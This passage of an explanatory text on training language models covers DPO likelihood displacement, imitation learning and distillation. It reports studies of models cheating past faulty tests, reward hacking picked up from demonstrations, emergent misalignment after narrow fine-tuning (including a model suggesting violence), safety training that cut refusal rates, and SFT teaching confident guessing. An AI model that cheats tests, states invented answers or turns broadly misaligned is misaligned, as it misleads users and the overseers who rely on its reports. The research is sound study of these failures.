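| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

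When the model learned to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability went mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". When the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. The results were similar with IPO and with models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

To choose a word, a language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and scores each token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's output vector. Training on a pair of one-word answers moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word's meaning.

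Suppose, for example, that the output vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state by $(-1) - (-2) = +1$, towards "Yes". If "Never", "No" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, one step changes them to 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46, and a second to 0.001, 0.13 and 0.86. The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" grows by one nat at each step, so the DPO loss keeps falling even as "Yes" becomes the most likely word.

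### Measuring which pairs cause displacement

In longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden states at each position. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response and $S_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

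A high score means the two responses have similar hidden states, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely tends to make the preferred one less likely too. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden state directly. This is a considerable simplification, so the score needs experimental support.

Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

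The score also depends on response length. Nearly all hidden states in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a long rejected response has a large $S_l$ and raises the score. Developers who want to filter data without favouring pairs with long preferred responses therefore need a version of the score that corrects for length.

### A model that learned to refuse less

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt, and the researchers used a judge model to identify refusals. They always labeled a refusal as preferred over a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

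After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. None of the comparisons trained the models to be helpful, so these falls were not the trade-off with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never", training on these pairs lowers the probability of one refusal relative to the other and can make both less likely. Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained only on pairs in which both responses complied.

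They tried two remedies. One was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with a response that complied. The other was to keep all the data and add an SFT term to the loss, as RPO does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In the example at the start of this section, the SFT term favours policy A over policy B at any positive $\lambda$, and when $\lambda$ is above about 0.1, it makes policy B worse than no training. In the refusal experiment, the SFT term kept refusals from falling, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

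Filtering worked well here partly because a comparison between two refusals contains almost no information about whether to refuse. In other tasks, similar pairs may be the most informative, such as two mathematical solutions that differ in one wrong step. Filtering out those pairs avoids the displacement they cause, but also removes what the model could have learned from them. Filtering also has to remove most of the data. When Razin and colleagues kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again.

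Shi and colleagues found that the SFT term made little difference when its weight was too small to change the preferred responses' likelihood, and that too high a likelihood could itself reduce quality. Meta and Nvidia nevertheless used a term of this kind to train Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4.

### When a fall is harmless

A preferred response should sometimes become less likely. In the three-response example used to derive DPO, $y_1$ has a higher reward than $y_3$, so labellers would usually prefer $y_1$. But the optimal policy lowers the probability of $y_1$ from 0.50 to 0.36, because $y_2$ has a higher reward than both.

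*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a more general argument that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. For responses drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

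which is never positive. If developers first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, it produces similar responses, so we should expect their log-probability to fall on average. But "inevitably" is too strong. The average covers everything the reference model writes, and preferred responses can still gain if rejected ones lose enough.

Shi and colleagues found that a moderate fall in the likelihood of preferred responses can accompany better answers. In their experiments with Cohere's models, win rates were highest at intermediate likelihoods, not where preferred responses were most likely and rejected ones least likely. Models that gave preferred responses a slightly lower likelihood produced more varied text and did better on new prompts, while models that gave them a higher likelihood recalled facts better. These are correlations across training runs, so they don't show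 that the fall caused the improvement.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. An open-ended question has many good answers, so the lost probability may well go to one of them. But when a model becomes less likely to refuse an unsafe request, much of the lost probability can go to responses that comply with it. The log-probability of the preferred response falls in both cases, so a developer has to sample from the trained model to find out which kind has occurred.

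### A penalty that covers two responses

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the DPO loss follows from the RLHF objective and also from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset.

A response whose probability is $t$ times its reference probability contributes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, t \log t$ to the KL divergence. This contribution is negative when $t$ is below 1 and lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37. Summed over all responses, the divergence can't be negative, because a fall in one probability requires a rise in another. But if the sum includes only the two labelled responses, both contributions can be negative, so making both responses less likely than under the reference model lowers the KL penalty. Pipano and colleagues show that an optimal policy for this restricted objective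 gives each labelled response at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unlabelled response has at least as high a learned reward.

SquaredPO, an alternative to DPO, replaces $t \log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. The implicit reward becomes $\beta(\log t)/t$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the preferred response's probability doesn't change, DPO has to make the rejected response 22,000 times less likely to put their implicit rewards one point apart. SquaredPO only has to make it about 6 times less likely, so it moves much less probability before the gradient fades. But $(\log t)/t$ never exceeds 0.37, so SquaredPO gives little incentive to make the preferred response more likely. In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

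### Implicit rewards without a limit

Displacement would do less damage if training stopped at a moderate gap, but when labels are unanimous, the problem that IPO addresses, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. In that case, the loss approaches its lowest value whenever the probability of every rejected response goes to zero and every preferred response keeps some probability, however small.

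Fisch and colleagues also study a policy that chooses each word independently, ignoring order. For example, such a policy might have a vocabulary of four equally likely words and be trained to prefer "good clear answer" to "good long answer". Training raises the score of "clear" and lowers that of "long". The preferred answer's probability starts at 1.6%, rises to 2.1% after the two scores have moved by one point each, then falls to 0.9% after two points and 0.2% after three. By then, the policy writes "clear clear clear" 75% of the time. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall in the implicit reward of preferred responses when training vision-language models with DPO.

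The remedy proposed by Fisch and colleagues brings back a reward model $r$, trained on the comparisons, and makes the policy match the size of each difference in reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)^2\right]$$

A reward model gives finite scores, so the target gap is finite. Developers can compute the scores once, before training the policy, and still avoid reinforcement learning. But this loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so on its own it doesn't stop both from becoming less likely. A more cautious version adds $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which grows when the policy rarely gives responses that the reference model often gives. Another version trains several reward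 models and lets the policy match whichever gives the lowest loss.

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation datasets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. They measured quality with a separate reward model that had supplied the labels. The new methods, especially the cautious versions, performed significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data and about as well on unbiased data. However, they lose one of DPO's main advantages because they need a reward model, and the policy can inherit that model's mistakes.

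### Rare responses and unlucky labels

With few comparisons, a policy can also learn the wrong preference by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that is rare in the data wins by chance, and training makes it much more likely. In Type II, a good response that is rare in the data loses by chance, and training makes the model stop producing it. Both result from sampling error, so they can occur even if labellers have no shared bias.

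Rashidinejad and Tian construct small examples with three responses and rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I example, there is at least a 10% chance that policies trained with DPO, IPO or SimPO earn over 0.15 less reward than the best available policy, however large the dataset. The 10% comes from multiplying 37%, a lower bound on the chance that a suitably rare comparison appears exactly once, by 27%, the chance that the worse of two responses is labelled as preferred when their rewards differ by 1. In the Type II example, the reference model is already the best policy, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1 with at least the same probability. Adding an SFT term doesn't prevent this, because the good response was labelled as rejected. These losses occur even when the KL divergence from the reference model is small.

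Their method, POWER, starts from an objective that rewards varied answers and assumes the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. In practice, the loss is close to SimPO's with an SFT term:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + 1}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + 1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

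where $\eta$ sets the weight of the SFT term. POWER avoids the Type I failure in their example but not the Type II failure. For that, POWER-DL adds dynamic labels. Each label starts at full strength and moves towards the value at which its pair would no longer change the policy. If a comparison is rare, the label reaches that value before the policy has moved far. If it is common, the policy learns the preference first.

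The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models based on Llama-3-8B. The models in the "base" columns were trained on an existing preference dataset, and those in the "instruct" columns were trained on responses sampled from the starting model.

| Method | HelpSteer2 base | HelpSteer2 instruct | UltraFeedback base | UltraFeedback instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
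| DPO with SFT term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL's largest gains over DPO came with the smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, where it scored 13.0 points higher on AlpacaEval and 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard. Dynamic labels account for 2 to 4 points of the AlpacaEval gains, so most of the 13 points comes from the rest of the loss. POWER-DL also changes how the loss treats length, so its better benchmark scores don't show that it corrected unlucky labels. Adding only the SFT term to DPO lowered its score in three of the four settings.

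### Collapse onto a single token

The probability that labelled responses lose often goes to text the model was already likely to produce. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* calls this the squeezing effect, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a more severe failure, in which the probability goes to a token that the model almost never produced.

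In one experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to rank four responses to driving situations, using the average log-probability per token as the score. On new examples, it ranked the best response first 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, almost every sample ended up repeating the fragment "textt". A similar collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models tested.

The cause was a shift in the hidden states, nearly the same for preferred and rejected responses. In four collapsed models, the shift lowered the scores of both by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3 nats on average, so it had little effect on the loss. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the original shift's effect from the collapsed Llama model's token scores reduced the share of degenerate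 samples from 100% to zero.

Ordinary DPO did not collapse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large the gap per token must be before each loss's gradient is close to zero. DPO sums log-ratios over the whole response, so each token has to contribute only a little. The table compares losses on Llama-2-7B, trained from the base model on UltraFeedback. Arrows show the change from the usual amount of training to three times as much.

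| Loss | Gap per token (nats) | Degenerate samples | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, with reference model | 42 | 99% → 99% | 26% → 17% |
| SimPO, training all parameters | 2.4 | 0.7% → 80% | 10% → 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% → 1% | 68% → 66% |

DPO's protection therefore doesn't come from the reference model. SimPO also did better when it started from a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning. It did not collapse, but with three times the training its win rate against that starting model fell from 63% to 34%.

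Remedies that support the preferred response's likelihood only partly worked. On the driving data, with three times the usual training, adding an SFT term still left 71% of the displaced probability on one token, though only 2% of samples were degenerate. DPO-Positive, which penalises the policy when the preferred response falls below its reference probability, left 81% on one token, and 24% of samples were degenerate. Removing the shared shift from the loss calculation for rejected responses, and penalising the shift directly, prevented collapse in all four models tested at up to three times the usual training. Most of these experiments used a single random seed.

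Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback, models that ranked held-out pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers. Ranking accuracy had correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 with the scores from two separate reward models. Rafailov and colleagues had found almost no relationship between ranking accuracy and quality for DPO. The 17 runs used different losses, some of which caused collapse, so the negative relationship may not hold among ordinary DPO runs.

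## Imitation: copying demonstrations instead of maximising a score

Several remedies for displacement add an SFT term to the DPO loss. SFT can also be used alone, and it needs only examples of good answers, with no comparisons or scores. Robotics researchers call it behaviour cloning.

### What SFT minimises

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrator gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The demonstrator may be one person, a team of writers or another model. The SFT loss is

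$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The sum is the log-probability of the whole response, so for a single prompt the average loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

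The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the demonstrator's answers are. Training can't change it, so minimising the SFT loss minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the model. The model being trained is the second argument of this divergence, whereas it is the first argument in RLHF's KL penalty.

Suppose that a demonstrator gives two good answers equally often and never gives a certain wrong one:

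| | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Wrong answer | $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Model B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The SFT loss is lower for model A, which is wrong one time in five, than for model B, which is never wrong but has nearly stopped giving the second good answer. The loss is large when the model misses something the demonstrator does. Adding something the demonstrator never does raises the loss only by taking probability away from the demonstrated answers. A model that matched the demonstrator exactly would have zero divergence in both directions, so the direction matters when the model is too limited, or the data too scarce, for an exact match.

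The SFT loss has no term for answer quality. It is lowest when the model behaves just like the demonstrator, so a model that gave better answers would have a higher loss. The demonstrations are the proxy for good behaviour. If 10% of them contain a certain error, a perfect imitator makes that error 10% of the time, whereas a policy trained against a reward model that scores the error highly may come to make it every time. Because imitation stops at matching the demonstrator, some safety proposals use it to restrain other kinds of training.

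### Copied errors and copied style

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early test of whether language models repeat human mistakes. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Models such as GPT-3 were trained mainly to predict text from the internet, which means imitating millions of unselected writers. A larger model predicts that text better, including its misconceptions. The scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the same problem can arise if hired demonstrators share a false belief.

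Imitation can fall short even when the demonstrator is strong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. In automatic tests, however, the fine-tuned models closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT on tasks that the training data did not cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which a few thousand examples can convey, but not the knowledge and reasoning behind it. The study covered only small models and 2023 data, but it was an early warning that human raters can reward style.

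### When the demonstrator knows more than the model

Imitating a demonstrator who is always right can still teach a model to make things up. Suppose an expert answers questions about when local bridges were built and always gives the correct year. The model's earlier training data included nothing about these bridges, so for a new one it assigns equal probability to 100 possible years.

If the model always states a year, its average loss on the expert's answer is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. If it instead says half the time that it doesn't know, which the expert never does, only half of its probability is left for the years, and the loss rises to $\log 200$, or 5.3 nats. SFT therefore teaches the model to state a year, although it will be wrong 99% of the time.

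More careful experts would not stop the model from guessing, because the right demonstration depends on what the model knows. If the question is when a bridge was built, the demonstration should give the year only if the model has read about that bridge, and otherwise admit ignorance. Training with a reward that scores a wrong year below an admission of ignorance can teach the model this distinction, because the reward applies to the model's own answers.

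Kalai and Vempala (2024) and Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that matching a distribution of text can conflict with being accurate. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*.

### Errors that compound

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token of text that the demonstrator wrote. When it generates an answer, it continues its own text instead. After one mistake, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another.

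Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the worst case. Suppose that a task has 100 steps worth one point each, and that the model errs on one step in a thousand in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If every error costs only its own step, the expected loss is 0.1 points. But if the first error ruins every later step, the loss is about

$$0.001 \times (100 + 99 + \dots + 1) \approx 5 \text{ points}$$

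For a task of 200 steps, the figure is about 20 points, so doubling the length quadruples the loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that can interact with the environment while learning.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the usual SFT loss does much better under assumptions closer to language modelling. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

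$$J(p) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ the maximum reward for one attempt, $n$ the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the model could represent. The number of steps does not appear in the formula. If an answer receives a single grade at the end, $R$ stays the same however long the answer is.

The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. The model and the demonstrator are in the same situation until the model first departs from what the demonstrator would do, so the proof can follow either one up to that point. An attempt that contains any departure can lose at most $R$, so the proof only has to bound the chance of a departure anywhere in the attempt. Training with the log loss limits this chance directly, because it fits the probability of the entire sequence. Longer demonstrations also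 contain more steps to learn from, so with a fixed number of demonstrations the error per step can fall as the task gets longer.

This requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step had its own parameters, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the number of steps and the quadratic growth would return. Foster and colleagues use this to reconcile their theorem with the earlier lower bound.

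The other conditions are harder to meet. The model has to be able to represent the demonstrator's policy, which it can't do when the demonstrator relies on knowledge the model lacks. People also phrase the same answer in many ways, and for such varied demonstrators the error bound generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many demonstrations. Language models also have an enormous $|\Pi|$. Counting every setting of a billion 32-bit parameters gives $\log|\Pi| \approx 22$ billion, and the bound would be useless until $n$ exceeded 100 billion. A finer measure of the model's flexibility might give a smaller figure.

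In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task. Simplified experiments on text generation gave a broadly similar but less clear result.

DAgger, an older remedy for compounding errors, lets the model act and asks the expert what to do in the situations the model reaches. Foster and colleagues prove that no such interactive method can improve on ordinary SFT for every class of policies, as long as the expert is one of those policies. They note that interaction may still help when the model can't represent the expert. Asking people to correct a model's half-finished answers is expensive, but a teacher model can score the model's own outputs token by token.

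### Demonstrations that contain gaming

A model can learn to exploit a score by imitating examples, even though imitation training involves no search for exploits. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and the models also became misaligned in other ways.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began, among other things, to suggest violence as a way to make quick money. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss only specifies what the model should do on the training prompts, so its behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises.

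Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how far such effects spread. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets, including insecure code, wrong mathematics and incorrect financial advice. They then tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on 3,202 items, leaving out any from the same domain as the training data. Their measure is the share of the possible deterioration that took place:

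$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

Averaged over behaviours and datasets, $\Delta$ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, and five of the other six models fell between about 0.2 and 0.3. Training on the same prompts with good answers produced almost no change, so the effect came from the content of the demonstrations rather than from fine-tuning itself.

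Both the highest and lowest figures should be read with caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method left part of the network unchanged in 48 of the 64 layers, which may explain why almost nothing changed. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once and chose the most blatant version of each dataset.

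A narrow test can miss the damage. Most earlier studies used eight open-ended questions introduced with the insecure-code experiment. On those questions, the eight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00, although $\Delta$ for discrimination was 0.18.

Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently across repeated runs in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. When they fine-tuned models on medical data, stopping early kept the models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. They also found larger models more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. The two groups used different models and tests, which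 could account for much of the disagreement.

Early stopping may leave the model worse at the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and did not find one that clearly reduced broad misalignment while learning the narrow task equally well. They could also use a model's internal activations from before the narrow fine-tuning to predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. This suggests that the behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task depends on the model's existing associations as well as on the demonstrations.

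One remedy, inoculation prompting, is meant to change how the model interprets the bad behaviour. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for or excuses the behaviour, then remove it afterwards. The technique was first developed for SFT. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems whose test cases were wrong, so that Llama-3.3-70B could pass only by cheating. Without inoculation, the model learned to cheat and became more misaligned in general. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models they tested.

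Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same result through imitation. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher than without the documents, at 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The model had learned to express the documents' attitude, but this did not control what it learned from later training.

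### Matching a demonstrator and earning reward

A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method and wording. SFT trains a model to reproduce how often a demonstrator would write each one, but a user needs only one correct solution. Joshi and colleagues argue that matching these frequencies is harder than producing a correct solution, and may be impossible even when producing one is easy. For example, if every answer to every question were correct, a model could get full reward without training, but no finite number of examples would show which answers a particular demonstrator prefers on new questions.

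They therefore assume that the true rule for marking answers belongs to a known set of rules, $\mathcal{R}$, without restricting how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers. Under this assumption, maximising likelihood can fail even if every demonstration is correct.

Suppose there are 20 possible answers and two candidate rules for which are correct. The true rule accepts 11 answers, the false rule accepts 10, and both rules accept only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. A policy is fitted to these demonstrations by choosing one of the rules and picking at random among the answers it accepts. The false rule gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 1/10 and the true rule gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule, and more demonstrations only increase that rule's advantage. The resulting policy is right 10% of the time.

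A language model would not fail this way, because it could learn to repeat the demonstrated answer. Joshi and colleagues' other counterexample lets the policy choose freely among the correct answers, but it assumes that training on some questions places almost no limit on the answers to new ones, whereas real networks generalise between questions. The examples show that a high likelihood does not guarantee reward, but they do not show how often SFT falls short for this reason.

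The method they propose instead keeps a weight for every candidate rule, all equal at the start. For each question, it

- gives the answer that is correct under the largest total weight of rules,
- looks at the demonstration and discards every rule under which it would be wrong,
- doubles the weight of each remaining rule under which the method's own answer would have been wrong.

The total weight never increases, because the method chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight. The doubled rules accept the demonstration but not that answer, so they can't outweigh the discarded rules that accept the answer but not the demonstration. The true rule is never discarded, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After $M$ mistakes it has weight $2^M$, which can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so the method makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes. With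 a million candidate rules, it makes at most 19. In the example with 20 answers, the method gives the one answer that both rules accept, so it is right from the first question.

The method does well by hedging across all the rules that remain, without learning which one is true or copying how the demonstrator chooses. When demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, a softer version of the update still guarantees nearly as much reward as they earn, given enough data. This guarantee depends on the demonstrations as a proxy and on the set of rules including the true one.

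Nobody has yet shown that this works for language models. A direct implementation has to store every candidate rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters used to describe them.

### Selection brings the score back

Developers can already aim imitation at reward more simply, by choosing demonstrations by score. In best-of-n fine-tuning, the model generates n answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best one, and the model is trained on these picks with the usual SFT loss. Data in which a model critiques and revises its own answers can similarly bring in a judge's preferences.

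The strength of the selection is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's own responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. If no two responses have the same score, the KL divergence from the original model is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

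For $n = 16$, this is $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.84 nats. The winner beats 94% of the model's responses on average. With ties or only a few possible responses, the formula gives an upper limit.

The scorer's errors come back along with the score. In Gans's example with three responses, described earlier, response C has the highest reward but the lowest quality, and the model gives it 2% of the time. A model that copied the winners perfectly would behave as follows:

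| $n$ | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.626 | 0.762 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.635 | 0.537 | 2.45 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.640 | 0.403 | 3.86 |

Quality rises and then falls, as it does when RLHF's penalty weakens. The last row also applies to two rounds of training with $n = 16$, because choosing the best of 16 responses, each already the best of 16, is equivalent to choosing the best of 256. Repeating a moderate selection over several rounds therefore has the effect of a very strong selection.

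In rejection sampling, the scorer marks each response as a pass or a fail, and SFT uses all the passes. If a share $q$ of the responses passes, the KL divergence of the passing responses' distribution from the model's original distribution is $-\log q$, or 1.39 nats when a quarter pass. For a single prompt, the average SFT gradient on the passing responses is the gradient of $\log q$, so the first update increases the pass rate, as would a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for passing. The gradient of $\log q$ is the gradient of $q$ divided by $q$, so prompts with low pass rates get more weight than in policy gradient if each prompt contributes equally to the training data.

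Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly 20% of the time and cheats its way past the tests 5% of the time. If SFT uses only the responses that pass, 80% of them are genuine, so a model that copies them perfectly will cheat 20% of the time instead of 5%. Another round doesn't change this rate, because every response now passes. On a harder problem that the model can't solve but can still cheat on 5% of the time, every response that passes is a cheat, so SFT unintentionally trains the model on demonstrations of reward hacking.

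## Distillation: a teacher model as the training signal

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher, which is usually larger or has had more training. The simplest method is SFT on the teacher's answers, though the student's errors can then compound.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead of the teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to every token the student wrote, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This resembles DAgger with a model as the expert. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a test of the final answer gives one result for the whole response.

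*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab and the developers of Qwen3 in which on-policy distillation matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with about a tenth of the computation. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites the DeepSeek-V4 report and a 2026 report from the Kimi team as examples of its use in large-scale training. These developers publish their methods, so the examples don't show how common distillation is among developers that don't publish theirs.

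### Which way the divergence runs

For a prompt $x$, the student $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher $\pi_T$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

This is the reverse KL. SFT on the teacher's answers minimises the forward KL, which reverses the roles of the two models. In the earlier example of a demonstrator with two equally common good answers, forward KL favoured the model that was wrong one time in five, whereas reverse KL favours the model that was never wrong but had nearly stopped giving the second good answer. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as letting a limited student concentrate on the teacher behaviour it can represent. This is often worthwhile for a small model, even though its answers become less varied.

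### Imitation in the form of reward maximisation

Reversing the sign of the loss turns it into an average reward:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big], \qquad r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

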